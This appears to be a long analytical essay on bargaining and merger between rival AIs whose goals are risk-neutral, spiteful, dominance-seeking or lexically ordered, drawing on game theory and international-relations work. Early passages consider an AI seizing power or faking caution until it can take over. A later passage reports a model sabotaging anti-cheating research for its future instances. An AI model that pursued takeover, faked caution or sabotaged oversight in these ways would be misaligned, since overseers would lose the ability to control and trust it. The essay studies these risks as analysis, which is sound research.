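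They also consider whether an AI that fears catastrophe might seize power to prevent one. In their example, rebellion lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent. Cooperation brings a payment that the AI can use to soften the damage, which leaves a 9.8 percent chance of an unmitigated catastrophe. Because this is slightly lower than 10 percent, the AI cooperates. The example depends on the payment still arriving in the middle of a catastrophe, which is a strong assumption.

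A third worry is that outsiders could also buy the AI's cooperation. The reply is that the AI would side with whichever payer it found more credible, so it would take a 51 percent chance of $394 from its developers over a 50 percent chance of the universe from someone else. This works as long as the developers are more credible.

The proposal leaves two difficulties. First, an AI that is almost certain it would win can't be paid to cooperate, because no promise is more reliable than its own success. Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker AIs will come first and that humans could pay them to help with safety research. Second, the training might not work. Developers can train an AI on small gambles, but they can't offer it a real chance to take over the world, and an AI with ambitious goals might fake caution until it got one. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found, however, that four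 frontier models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose, at least up to $10 million. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training on a described character can make smaller models risk-averse in unfamiliar situations, but leaves open whether their preferences are coherent enough for anyone to pay them to cooperate. Some critics would prefer bold AIs, which might attempt a takeover early, fail, and give everyone a clear warning. Thornley has answered that an AI won't try until it has some real chance of success.

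An AI with this utility function and an even chance of winning a war against a rival AI for the universe would accept a guaranteed payment of about $70 instead. In a merger, its allotment is also less sensitive to its weight in the compromise utility function. If the other party's utility is linear in dollars, doubling the cautious AI's weight raises its allotment by about $70, whereas doubling a linear AI's weight could give it everything.

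The incentive to train an AI for caution doesn't carry over to rival AIs. Humans who train their own AI to accept $394 keep the rest of the universe, but a developer whose AI accepted that deal from a rival's AI would be giving the rest to the rival. That developer would have every reason to train for boldness instead, unless both sides could commit to caution together and check that the other had done so. The condition about trust is also harder to meet, because the AI has to think it is more likely to be paid than to win, and once the rival controls everything else, no one can make it pay.

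## Goals of outranking, dominating or harming the rival

The AIs considered so far mind losing resources to a rival only because they want the resources themselves. If B's share came from somewhere else, A wouldn't care how large it was. Other agents would care how much a rival has even when it takes nothing from them. A company that wants to be the largest in its market loses ground when a competitor grows, even if its own sales hold steady, and a person bent on revenge will accept a loss to harm an enemy.

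A positional goal depends on how much an agent has compared with others. A dominance-seeking goal is a positional goal that the agent achieves only if it ranks above its rivals or controls them. Spite is an intrinsic wish to frustrate another agent's preferences. An AI that hurts a rival only to discourage future attacks isn't spiteful in this sense, and would stop if the punishment had no effect.

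### What hostility adds to the price of peace

One formula can represent both positional goals and spite. If r_A and r_B are the resources that A and B end up with, A's utility is

u_A = r_A − k · r_B,

where k measures how much A minds B's having resources. The base case has k = 0. For k between 0 and 1, the same utility can be written as (1 − k) · r_A + k · (r_A − r_B), so the agent cares partly about what it has and partly about its lead. At k = 1 it cares only about its lead. Above 1, even the wish to lead doesn't explain its choices. An AI with k = 2 would give up one unit of its own to destroy 0.6 of a unit of B's, although this reduces its lead, and only spite accounts for that.

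As before, p is A's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the resources that war destroys. With a peaceful share x, A's utility is x − k(1 − x). War leaves A with p(1 − d) on average and B with (1 − p)(1 − d). A therefore prefers peace when

x − k(1 − x) > p(1 − d) − k(1 − p)(1 − d),

which simplifies to

x > p(1 − d) + d · k/(1 + k).

The first term is the share A would demand if it were indifferent to B. The second is an extra demand, equal to a fraction k/(1 + k) of what war would destroy. Peace saves d in total. If both AIs have the same k, both make the extra demand, and the width of the bargaining range is

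d − 2d · k/(1 + k) = d(1 − k)/(1 + k).

If only one AI is hostile, the width is d/(1 + k), which shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. The table covers the base case, where d is 0.2 and the chances are even. The fourth column shows by how many percentage points each AI could overestimate its own chance of winning before the range closed.

| k | A's acceptable shares, both hostile | Width | Overconfidence the range can absorb | Width if only A is hostile |
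|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 to 0.600 | 0.200 | 12.5 points each | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 to 0.533 | 0.067 | 4.2 points each | 0.133 |
| 0.7 | 0.482 to 0.518 | 0.035 | 2.2 points each | 0.118 |
| 0.9 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.011 | 0.7 points each | 0.105 |
| 1 | none | 0 | none | 0.100 |

When the two AIs have different values of k, a range exists as long as the product of those values is below 1. An AI with k = 2 can settle with one whose k is 0.4, but not with one whose k is 0.6.

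If only A is hostile, A also gets better terms. With k = 1 for A and 0 for B, A's share has to be between 0.5 and 0.6, and Nash's rule sets it at 0.55. Each AI therefore has a reason to become hostile before the talks, much as each had a reason to become bolder, and the danger is the same if both do it.

### Why destruction deters less

In the base case, war leaves each AI 0.1 worse off than an even split. A hostile AI also loses 0.1, but it counts B's loss of 0.1 as a gain of 0.1k. Its net loss is therefore 0.1(1 − k), which is 0.05 at k = 0.5 and zero at k = 1. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton likewise describes how harm to its opponent partly offsets a spiteful agent's own losses from conflict.

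More destructive weapons don't solve this. At k = 0.5, they widen the range to only a third of its usual width. At k = 1, the two utilities always add up to zero, and a war that destroyed 90 percent of everything would be no worse for either AI than an even split. The same is true for an AI that cares only about its percentage of whatever survives, since the percentages add up to 100 with or without a war.

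Lotteries don't help either, though they were the best remedy for bold AIs. The formula is linear, so A values a 50% chance of getting all the resources the same as getting half of them for certain.

When k is above 1, both AIs would rather have nothing each than split the resources evenly. At k = 2, for example, each values an even split at −0.5 and war at −0.4, so no division of the resources can keep the peace. But each values having nothing at 0 if the rival also has nothing. Both would therefore prefer a treaty to destroy all the resources, or leave them unused, over a war that destroys only some of them.

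Clifton considers the extremes unlikely, such as pure spite, where an agent behaves as though its aim were to minimize another's utility, or unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything except its preferred settlement. Clifton is more concerned about milder versions, which narrow the range of possible settlements and so make every other cause of war more dangerous, including bluffing, promises that neither side can enforce, and incompatible demands. As the overconfidence column shows, two AIs with k = 0.9 could settle, but a misjudgment of one percentage point on each side is enough to prevent it.

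### Spiteful traders

Some economic theory suggests that even moderate, one-sided spite can prevent a deal. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) models small markets in which each trader's utility is its own satisfaction plus or minus some fraction of everyone else's. The two sides of the market own different goods. Each trader decides separately how much to offer, and the ratio of the total offers sets the price.

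One example has two traders on each side of a market. The spiteful traders on the first side subtract half of each opposite trader's satisfaction from their own, while those on the second side care only about themselves. The gains from trade are large, at least for the first few units, but in the only equilibrium nobody offers anything. Any offer from the spiteful traders would make the other side better off, and they would dislike that more than they would like what they received in return.

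This result is consistent with the last column of the table, where one-sided hostility always leaves some room for agreement, because the traders in the example do have a deal available. If each spiteful trader gives a quarter of a unit of its good for 0.4 of a unit of the other, then by the example's utility functions each spiteful trader gains about 0.13 and each of the others gains 0.10. This exchange doesn't happen in the market because nobody can make an offer conditional on a price. Altruism can also stop trade in this market, since a trader who cares about a competitor on its own side may offer nothing to avoid lowering the competitor's price. The result therefore shows a risk of relying on separate, unconditional offers when somebody is spiteful. That risk is smaller for two AIs that can negotiate a binding package.

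### What a weighted sum does with hostile goals

Suppose A and B both have hostility k and build a successor with weights w_A and w_B. Collecting the terms gives

U = (w_A − k · w_B) · r_A + (w_B − k · w_A) · r_B.

With equal weights and k below 1, both coefficients are positive and equal, so all full divisions tie, as they did in the base case. At k = 1, the parties' utilities are exact opposites and cancel. Both coefficients are zero, and the successor has no preference between an even split, a universe full of paperclips and an empty one. If the weights differ even slightly at k = 1, the successor pursues the goal of the party with the larger weight. Above k = 1, equal weights make both coefficients negative, and the successor would destroy both sides' resources. This is another form of the treaty described above, and A and B would be right to sign it by their own standards, though anyone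 else who wanted to use the resources would be worse off.

When the weights are unequal, the successor can gain by destroying resources even if k is well below 1. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with k = 0.7, the coefficient on A's resources is 0.6 − 0.28 = 0.32 and the coefficient on B's is 0.4 − 0.42 = −0.02. The successor will therefore move whatever it can from B's purposes to A's. It also gains by destroying any of B's resources that are useless to A, such as thumbtacks that already exist, which it would have left alone without the hostility.

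Diminishing returns preserved Alexander's 60-40 mix earlier, but they don't preserve it here, because hostility magnifies any inequality in the weights. Suppose each AI's satisfaction is again the logarithm of its own share, but each now subtracts k times the other's satisfaction. At k = 0.5, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the logarithms of the two shares coefficients of 0.4 and 0.1, which produces an 80-20 division. At k = 0.7, the coefficient for B's share is negative, so the successor wants B to have as little as possible.

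Dividing the resources by treaty in proportion to strength fails at the same point. Let A's chance of victory be 0.6 and k again be 0.7. B values a 60-40 division at 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.02. War leaves A with 0.48 and B with 0.32 on average, which is a 60-40 division of four-fifths of the resources. B values this at −0.016 and would rather fight, because shrinking both shares by a fifth brings its negative utility closer to zero. Nash's rule avoids war by giving a 58-42 division, which B values at 0.014.

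A safer design is available as long as both values of k are below 1. Some division of a spare unit between two such AIs would make both better off than destroying it. They can therefore leave the hostile terms out of the successor, tell it to preserve the total, and fix the division in their agreement. A weighted sum of their full utilities could not make both better off than this design does. The design requires each AI to disclose its k accurately, because the range of acceptable divisions depends on both values, but each gains by exaggerating its own.

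### Hostile goals and insecure neighbors

Political scientists argued in the late 1980s and early 1990s about whether states have goals like these. Joseph Grieco, a realist, claimed in 1988 that states behave as "defensive positionalists". In his view, no authority above states enforces promises, so a state will turn down a beneficial arrangement if it expects its partner to gain more. Grieco wrote the state's utility as V − g(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and g is its sensitivity to the gap.

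Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula permits deals that Grieco's account rules out. For example, a state might expect 25 units from an arrangement that gives its partner 60. On Grieco's account, the state should refuse because its partner gains more. But if g is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, and it accepts because this is positive. Lieshout concluded that the formula misrepresents realism. He also objected that Grieco had neglected what happens without a deal. A state may hate an alliance that benefits its partner far more, but still join if the alternative is certain destruction.

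Grieco's formula is more useful for judging a merger than the doctrine it was meant to express. Dividing it by 1 + g gives V − kW, where k = g/(1 + g) is below 1 however large g is. Two AIs that followed the formula would therefore always have some settlement that both preferred to war. In the base case, the range of such settlements has a width of 0.2/(1 + 2g), which is 0.067 when g is 1 and about 0.01 when g is 10.

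Realists argue that a state cares whether its rival gains more because it wants to survive. Course material from the Open University quotes Kenneth Waltz, the best-known realist, as arguing that states pass up large mutual gains because each fears what the other will do with its added strength. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) builds on this with a model that ties the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face, whereas earlier writers had mostly traced the dispute to different assumptions about what states want. In Powell's model, the same state may care a great deal about its rival's gains in one environment and hardly at all in another.

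For two AIs, this distinction can decide whether a merger is possible. Suppose A minds B's having resources only because B might use them to attack. A will bargain as though its k were high, but a merger leaves no separate B to attack anyone, so the successor can treat A's k as zero. A partition is worse for this pair, because B keeps resources it could use against A. If A's hostility is intrinsic, a merger doesn't remove it, since A still objects to any resources the successor spends on B's goal. A's behavior during the rivalry won't show which kind of hostility it has. The test is whether A would still give something up to reduce B's resources if B could never use them against it.

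*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a teacher's essay on the dispute between the absolute-gains and relative-gains camps, argues that both wasted their effort. When two states divide a fixed good, a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other, so every gain is relative. This is true of the division, even for the AIs in the base case, which are directly opposed about every share between 0.4 and 0.6. But those AIs agree that war is worse than any of those shares, while a pair with k = 1 does not agree on this. The essay also points out that much of the debate relied on repeated games, in which players cooperate because they will meet again. There may be no second round if one side can eliminate the other, and this concern applies to AIs too.

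### More rivals, other yardsticks

Positional goals impede cooperation most when there are only two parties. Snidal (1991) found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that a concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, but that this effect weakens as more competitors join. Suppose an AI's utility is its own holdings minus k times the average holdings of its rivals, and it can make a deal that gives it and one partner a gain of 1 each and costs nobody else anything. If there are n AIs, the deal raises its utility by 1 − k/(n − 1). At k = 1 this is zero with two AIs, 0.5 with three and 0.9 with eleven, because the partner's gain raises the average less when there are more rivals.

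*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993) continues the argument in an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal. Grieco objected that Snidal had assumed away the realists' concerns, and that Powell's model, though constructive, omitted other reasons why states might be sensitive to gaps in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of the number of states doesn't depend on the disputed assumptions. Lombardi and Tonin mention a parallel result in economics, that concern for others doesn't affect the outcome in a market with a continuum of traders.

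When there are many AIs, even strongly positional ones may be able to merge in pairs. But each merger leaves fewer rivals, and the last must be between the only two AIs left. Dai thought mergers might stall at that stage because there would be no third party, and positional goals are another reason they might stall then.

The rivals may also be competing for different things. If A wants more computing power than B, and B wants more territory than A, both can come first. A partition, or a successor that runs A's computers and looks after B's land, can give each of them its full lead. This works less well when one resource can be used to gain the other, for example when territory can hold solar panels that power computers. If both AIs want more general power than the other, they can't both come first.

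A may instead want to outdo a third system, C, in which case its utility is r_A − k · r_C. B's share doesn't appear in this utility, so A can bargain with B as if k were zero, and the two might even merge to overtake C. Whether a positional goal is an obstacle therefore depends on whom the agent compares itself with, and on what scale.

One reply is that positional agents nearly always want something absolute as well, which means that k is below 1. This is plausible for agents that need resources to do anything, but it isn't logically necessary. Even if k is below 1, a value close to 1 leaves little room to bargain. Two AIs with k = 0.95, which care a little about absolute gains, have a bargaining range of only 0.005.

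### When only one can rule

A dominance-seeking AI doesn't fit the standard bargaining model, because it places no value on a partial win. In that model, the war lottery can be read as either a chance of winning the whole resource or a proportion of it, and the two readings are mathematically identical, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. But suppose A has utility 1 if it ends up in control of B and 0 otherwise, and B has the same goal toward A. The two readings then have different values, because an equal split of the resources leaves neither AI in control and is worth 0 to both, while an even chance of victory is worth 0.5 to each.

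Every partition is therefore worse than war for both sides. A fair draw for control is exactly as good as war, because the winner rules either way and doesn't mind that war leaves only four fifths of the resources. Neither side therefore has a reason to prefer peace.

A bargaining range can be restored if the war might have no winner, because it ruins both sides or lets a third party take over, or if the AIs also value resources. If the risk of no winner is 0.2, each AI expects only 0.4 from fighting, and both prefer any lottery that gives A between a 40 and a 60 percent chance of winning. If each AI values having all the resources as much as ruling, war is worth 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 to it, while an even lottery for both control and all the resources is worth 1. Each would then accept any chance above 45 percent. In both cases, the loser of the lottery has to submit to the winner, which is what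 it most wanted to avoid.

When A and B each want to rule, merging their goals into one utility function does not seem to help at first. A successor that maximizes 0.6 times "A rules" plus 0.4 times "B rules" puts A in charge. With equal weights, it is indifferent between the two, and the parties have to add a random draw to choose the ruler. If the successor is neither A nor B and keeps power itself, it satisfies neither of them.

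Whether two AIs that each want to rule can merge depends on whether each would regard the merged successor as itself. A paperclip AI doesn't care who makes the paperclips, so it can hand the job to anyone reliable. The goal "I rule" is indexical, meaning that what it refers to depends on who holds it, as with the words "here" and "now". An AI that identifies itself with one particular running system will regard any newly built successor as someone else. An AI that considers itself the same after a software update or a move to new hardware might regard the successor as itself, especially if the merger happened by gradual modification and the successor kept its memories. If both parents would see the successor this way, both get utility 1, which no war or draw could achieve, and two goals that seemed perfectly opposed are easy to merge.

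An AI could also count the successor's rule as partly its own, worth a fraction s of ruling alone. Merging is then worth s and fighting is worth the AI's chance of victory, so it merges only if s is larger. This means s has to exceed 0.5 in an even contest and 0.7 for an AI with a 70 percent chance of winning, so the stronger party is harder to persuade.

The successor's goal is also hard to word. If A copies "I rule" into it unchanged, "I" refers to the successor. The two parents' goals become identical, so the weights no longer matter, but A gains nothing unless it already identifies with the successor. If A writes its own name into the goal instead, the successor has to keep A in existence and able to rule, and B will want the same for itself. An AI that identifies only with its current self has this problem even with an exact copy, which would want to rule in its place.

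Nobody knows how common such goals would be among AIs. In a comment on an essay about the question, Alex Meinke finds it plausible that training several agents against one another would produce indexical goals, but thinks other kinds of training discourage them, such as training on long tasks in which one instance of a model has to hand its work over to the next. Meinke also cites an experiment in which a model that had learned to value reward tried to sabotage research against cheating so that future instances of itself could get reward more easily. That model's concern extended at least to its successors, but they shared its goal, whereas a merged agent would get half of its goal from a rival.

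## Goals with absolute priorities

For an agent with a lexical priority, any gain on its first goal outweighs every possible gain on its second, so it refuses some trades whatever it is offered. The word "lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where a later letter matters only if all the earlier ones are the same. In a blog post, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, Michael Huemer describes moral theorists who forbid the intentional killing of an innocent person even to save the rest of the world. They agree that saving the world matters, but they rank rights above benefits of any size.

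### Why a single number fails

Suppose A guards an archive. A's first goal is for the archive to survive, and its second is to make paperclips. Three outcomes are possible: the archive survives and A makes paperclips, the archive survives but A makes none, or the archive perishes. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 rank these outcomes correctly as long as each is certain.

These utilities fail to represent A's preferences once A has to choose between gambles. A won't accept a one-in-a-billion risk to the archive in exchange for paperclips. But a gamble that yields the best outcome except for that tiny risk has an expected utility of almost 2, while playing safe has a utility of only 1. Any other utilities that are higher for the best outcome than for the middle one have the same problem, because a small enough risk still gives the gamble the higher expected utility. A rejects the gamble however small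 the risk, which violates the continuity axiom.

The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out a replacement in the early 1950s, and Peter Fishburn gave a simpler derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971). Each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one. For A, the first entry is 1 if the archive survives and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the quantity of paperclips. To value a gamble, A averages each entry separately. It then chooses the option with the highest first entry and uses the second only to break exact ties. So a plan with a 99 percent chance of saving the archive and no paperclips, (0.99, 0), beats a plan with a 98 percent chance and a million paperclips, (0.98, 1,000,000).

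*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) shows that, when the number of possible outcomes is finite, an agent's choices can be represented by a list of utility functions in strict order of priority exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Continuity is the only standard expected-utility axiom dropped. With n outcomes, the list needs at most n − 1 utility functions. One of the paper's examples is an investor who first minimizes the chance of ruin and then, among the options that tie, picks the one with the highest expected wealth.

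### Harsanyi's theorem with lists

Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum assumed continuity, so it doesn't cover A. *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) proves that his conclusion survives almost unchanged. The proof assumes only that the parties and the merged agent have transitive preferences that obey independence. If the merged agent is indifferent whenever all the parties are, its utility is a linear combination of theirs, except that the utilities may now be lists. The stronger unanimity conditions again rule out negative weights.

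The theorem also covers agents that can't compare some options, but for these agents the 2017 result does not in general give a plain sum of utilities. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) recovers the sum by adding a condition. If one party can't compare two options and every other party finds the first at least as good as the second, the merged agent must not rank the first at least as high as the second. So if A can't compare two plans and B is indifferent between them, a successor built this way can't rank them either, and the parties have to tell it what to do in such cases.

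So a merger is still formally possible when A has a lexical goal, but the successor needs a list too if it is to respect A's preferences fully. If its utility were a single number, it would have to care somewhat about paperclips, because A wants them and B may not mind. It would then accept a small enough risk to the archive for enough paperclips, even where B was indifferent and A objected.

### Who gives way

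Let a₁ stand for the archive's chance of survival, a₂ for A's paperclips, and b for B's utility, which is an ordinary number. A unit of a₁ outweighs any amount of a₂, and the successor has to preserve that priority. How a unit of b compares with units of a₁ and a₂ is still open. If the successor can compare any two outcomes, there are five possibilities, where w is a positive weight.

| What the successor compares, in order | Who gives way |
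|---|---|
| b, then a₁, then a₂ | A, on everything |
| a₁ + w·b, then a₂ | A and B trade the archive's safety against B's goal; paperclips only break ties |
| a₁, then b, then a₂ | B gives way to the archive, and A's paperclips give way to B |
| a₁, then a₂ + w·b | B gives way to the archive; below that, paperclips and B's goal trade off |
| a₁, then a₂, then b | B, on everything |

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the parties to negotiate the weights. If they rank their goals in lists, they also have to negotiate the order, and the theorem doesn't help with that. A would prefer its archive to have absolute priority in the successor, but it doesn't need this to agree to the merger. The alternative is war, and a successor that sometimes gives up a little of the archive's safety for other goals may still protect the archive much better than a war would.

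In *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026) propose a related rule for governments. A "lexitarian" planner adds up everyone's welfare on the most basic needs, such as food, and compares the totals. The planner does the same for the next class of needs only if these totals are equal. Two conditions of life belong to the same class if enough people in either one would be at least as good as one person in the other. The rule may allow the planner to sacrifice some people's nutrition for others' medicine, but never for art classes.

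The successor that compares a₁ first and then a₂ + w·b resembles a lexitarian planner. Rusonik and colleagues let the planner set the classes, guided by social consensus, rather than taking them from individuals' preferences. But rival AIs have no planner to do this, and each would gain by having its own goal promoted to the top class. The rule doesn't determine whether B's thumbtacks belong in the same class as the archive or the paperclips.

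Putting every utility on the same scale from 0 to 1 isn't fair either. Rusonik and colleagues imagine a believer, whose best and worst outcomes are Heaven and Hell, and an atheist, whose best and worst outcomes are earthly. On a common scale, material goods make up a tiny part of the believer's range and a large part of the atheist's, so a planner who maximizes the sum of their utilities gives the atheist all the material goods. A would be in the believer's position, because the more its archive matters to it, the less its paperclips count on the common scale.

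Careless wording can also allow trades that the ranking was meant to forbid. In another of their examples, the planner puts well-fed people in the top class and hungry people below them, and counts a space trip as a small improvement in a well-fed person's life. Enough space trips for the well-fed then outweigh letting one of them starve, because both changes affect the total for the top class. The planner avoids this by ranking food and space trips as separate needs, instead of ranking whole lives. A would have to insist on the same separation, because a top entry that measured "how good things are where the archive survives" would let enough paperclips outweigh a risk to the archive.

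### A top priority that is cheap to satisfy

Suppose that, in the base case, A can make the archive perfectly safe by spending 0.05 of the resources on it, and that B would scrap it after a victory. The archive then has a 50 percent chance of surviving a war, and is certain to survive under any settlement that leaves A at least 0.05. B accepts any settlement in which A gets less than 0.6, so the bargaining range runs from 0.05 to 0.6, nearly three times its usual width.

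B is likely to get most of the benefit. Nash's rule requires numerical utilities, so suppose that the archive is worth M times as much to A as using all the resources for paperclips. Once M exceeds about 1.85, Nash's rule gives A exactly 0.05 and B the remaining 0.95. A's absolute priority puts it in a weak bargaining position here, because a breakdown in the talks would endanger the archive, which matters more to A than anything else.

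Goals of this form may be fairly common among agents with absolute priorities. Blume and colleagues note that any preference about whether a constraint holds can be written lexicographically, and Rusonik and colleagues let a planner's first entry record only whether each person has enough. Merging with such an agent is easy if it needs little to have enough. If the archive required 0.7 of the resources, no sure division would satisfy both sides, though both would still prefer a fair draw to war, as two bold AIs do. If the archive required 0.9, A would lose it even by winning a war, because only 0.8 of the resources would be left. A would then prefer any lottery with some chance of saving the archive, however small, over war.

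### A top priority that is never quite safe

Suppose instead that the archive takes no resources to maintain but nothing can make it perfectly safe. In peacetime it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed, and each tenth of the resources that goes to protection halves that chance. The first tenth lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the last by about 0.001.

A successor that gives the archive absolute priority uses all its resources to protect it, because even the last tenth adds some safety. Paperclips and thumbtacks are also among the successor's goals, but neither ever affects a decision, so B gets nothing and would rather fight for its 0.4.

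A lower-priority goal affects a choice only when the options tie on every higher priority, which may rarely happen. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* describes someone who cares about immortality first and the color of socks second, and argues that this person should almost never choose socks by color. If two options seem equally good for immortality, the person should keep thinking until they find a difference, and consider color only when time runs out, as in the last seconds of an online auction. Rusonik and colleagues admit that exact ties are unlikely in government budgets too, but they answer that governments can measure needs only roughly, so a small grant to the opera may make no noticeable difference to hunger. This defense is reasonable for a government, but a superintelligence that can measure smaller differences will find fewer ties.

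However, A's lexical priority now hardly affects the bargaining. If paperclips never affect its choices, A behaves like an ordinary agent whose only goal is the archive's safety, with steeply diminishing returns from protection. It also prefers nearly any settlement to war, because even with no extra protection the archive has a 99 percent chance of surviving in peacetime, compared with about 50 percent in a war. The two AIs could therefore divide the resources by treaty at any point where A gets less than 0.6. They could also build a successor that maximizes a₁ + w·b, but B would refuse to build one that always puts the archive first.

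### Two top priorities that clash

Now suppose B's first goal is to destroy the archive and its second is thumbtacks. War gives each AI a 50 percent chance of achieving its first goal. A rejects any settlement that gives the archive a lower chance of survival than that, and B rejects any that gives it a higher one. The only settlement left is a random draw that gives the archive exactly a 50 percent chance. Since this draw and war are equally good for each AI's first goal, both AIs choose between them based on their second goals. They prefer peace if the agreement also gives each of them more than 0.4 of the resources on average.

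This leaves slightly more room for a settlement than in the case of two AIs that cared only about their lead over each other, since they had no reason to prefer any settlement to war. But the agreement has no margin for error. If A believes its chance of winning is 50.1 percent and B thinks the odds are even, no draw satisfies both, and offering either side more resources won't change that.

A weighted sum handles the clash badly. With equal weights, the two first goals cancel, and the successor uses its second entry to decide what happens to the archive. If the building contains any useful metal, the successor scraps it for thumbtacks or paperclips, so B gets its first goal by accident. A can foresee this and will refuse. With unequal weights, the party with the larger weight gets its first goal, and the other would rather have fought. As in other disputes over a prize that can't be divided,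 the parties have to draw lots themselves.

The clash is milder if both AIs want the archive to survive but each wants to run it. If a war might destroy the archive, both would rather settle control by lottery, at any of a range of odds, than fight. The same is true of two AIs that each want to rule, if a war might leave neither in charge.

### What deters an agent with an absolute priority

Suppose a proposed settlement gives A's archive a 90 percent chance of survival, perhaps because B's factories will stand nearby, and war gives it a 90.0001 percent chance. A will choose war for the extra one-in-a-million chance, even if B offers A all the resources. A will also fight if war would destroy nearly everything else, as long as the destruction doesn't affect the archive's chances.

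An ordinary AI may behave the same way if it values the archive enough. If the archive is worth M times all the resources, an extra one-in-a-million chance is worth M/1,000,000. Each side loses 0.1 in a war in the base case, so the AI fights when M is above 100,000. But a large enough material loss would deter only the ordinary AI.

The same arithmetic makes A easy to win over if B improves the archive's chance. If B moves one factory and this raises the chance to 90.0001 percent, the first entries tie and A compares the material results, which favor peace. If B moves two factories and the chance rises to 90.0002 percent, A prefers the settlement even if it gets no resources. A negotiator can get almost anything from such an agent in return for a small concession that serves its first goal, while offering it money is a waste of time.

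Losing resources does deter A when it needs them for its first goal, protecting the archive. If A would spend every spare resource on that goal, a war that destroys a fifth of them makes the archive less safe even if A wins.

### Sacred values

Human disputes over holy land or abortion look like clashes of absolute priorities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has written several papers on how people respond to trade-offs involving such "sacred values". Tomasik, drawing on research in this area, reports that offering people money to give up a sacred value makes them less willing to compromise. The effect has also appeared in newer disputes, such as the one over Iran's nuclear program.

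A lexical priority alone wouldn't explain why a payment would harden someone's refusal. An agent like A ignores money while its first goal is at stake and welcomes it as a tiebreaker, so an added payment should never make a deal worse. If a payment does harden a refusal, taking the money probably counts as a betrayal of the sacred value. The payment would then lower the first entry in the list as well as raise the second, and the remedy would be to leave it out, since a larger payment wouldn't help.

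People are more willing to compromise on one sacred value when offered a concession on another, and Tomasik concludes that compromise with them needs more than one currency. McCarthy and colleagues give an example that shows how such preferences can be consistent. A person wants fame, love and money. Two units of fame are better than one of love, and two units of love are better than one of fame, but the person can't say whether one unit of fame is better or worse than one of love. Either is infinitely more valuable than money. This person will not sell love for any sum but will exchange one unit of it for two of fame. If A guarded an observatory as well as an archive and gave both the same level of priority, B could compensate A for a small risk to one by making the other safer.

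### Agents that never forgive

An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than settle for less than it demands. Its preferences can also be written as a list. The first entry is 1 if the agent gets its demand or keeps punishing, and 0 if it settles for less. The second entry is the agent's material results.

Suppose an unforgiving A demands 0.55 of the resources and B is the ordinary AI of the base case. B gives in, because that leaves it with 0.45, more than the 0.4 it expects from war. If A demands 0.65, B does better by fighting. Two unforgiving AIs can settle if their demands add up to no more than 1. If each demands 0.55, they fight, even though an even split would give each only 0.05 less than it demands. Clifton compares such a pair to agents that have made incompatible commitments, except that neither chose to be committed.

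This differs from spite, because an unforgiving agent doesn't object to its rival's success once its own demand is satisfied. A successor can therefore serve it easily if the demand is modest. Clifton cites a result by Abreu and Sethi (2003) that makes unforgivingness harder to dismiss. In a simple bargaining model, a minority of such agents can persist under evolution if being more rational carries a penalty. The example with B suggests one reason for this: stubbornness helps an agent when the other side is flexible.

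### Thresholds

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolute priorities face a problem whenever outcomes are uncertain. If every probability of harm counts, however small, the priority becomes absurdly demanding, as with the successor that spends everything on the archive. If only harm that is certain counts, the priority almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to ignore risks below some threshold, which leads to paradoxical cases. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues instead that theories with such priorities can give satisfactory guidance when outcomes are uncertain.

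The problem with thresholds also arises easily in a merger. Suppose the successor ignores any risk to the archive below one in 1,000, and so approves a factory that carries a risk of one in 2,000. If it approves a thousand such factories and the risks are independent, the archive has a 39 percent chance of being destroyed, even though no single decision crossed the threshold. B would therefore have a strong incentive to propose its projects in small pieces.

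The parties can avoid this by limiting the total risk over the successor's whole existence. In the example where each tenth of the resources halves a 1 percent risk, a limit of 0.5 percent requires 0.1 of the resources and a limit of 0.1 percent requires about 0.33. B would accept either. A limit of 0.01 percent requires about 0.66, which is too much for B.

A limit on total risk still has two defects. It gives no guidance if a new danger pushes the unavoidable risk above the limit, so the agreement needs a second rule for that situation. It also violates independence. With a limit of 0.1 percent, the successor prefers a 0.08 percent risk plus some thumbtacks to no risk and no thumbtacks. If the same 50 percent chance of losing the archive is added to both options, the risks become 50.04 and 50 percent. Both exceed the limit, so a successor that minimizes risk in that situation chooses the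 option without thumbtacks. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor its extension to lists applies to a successor that violates independence.

### Very large weights

A finite weight on the archive avoids both defects. Rusonik and colleagues reject finite weights for governments because enough space trips would then outweigh a person's starvation. This objection has less force for A and B because the resources they dispute are limited. If using all of them for thumbtacks is worth 1 and the archive's survival is worth 1,000, thumbtacks can justify adding a risk of up to one in 1,000 to the archive, but never destroying it.

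But very large weights bring back the original problem. In the same example of halving risks, a successor that values the archive at 100 times all of B's thumbtacks spends 0.28 of the resources on protection. At a weight of about 920 it spends 0.6, the most B will tolerate. Above about 14,800 it spends everything, as if the priority were absolute. The weight has to be large enough to protect the archive and small enough to leave B something, and in this example a wide range of weights does both. A will argue for the top of that range but prefers any weight in it to war.

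### Fixed constraints

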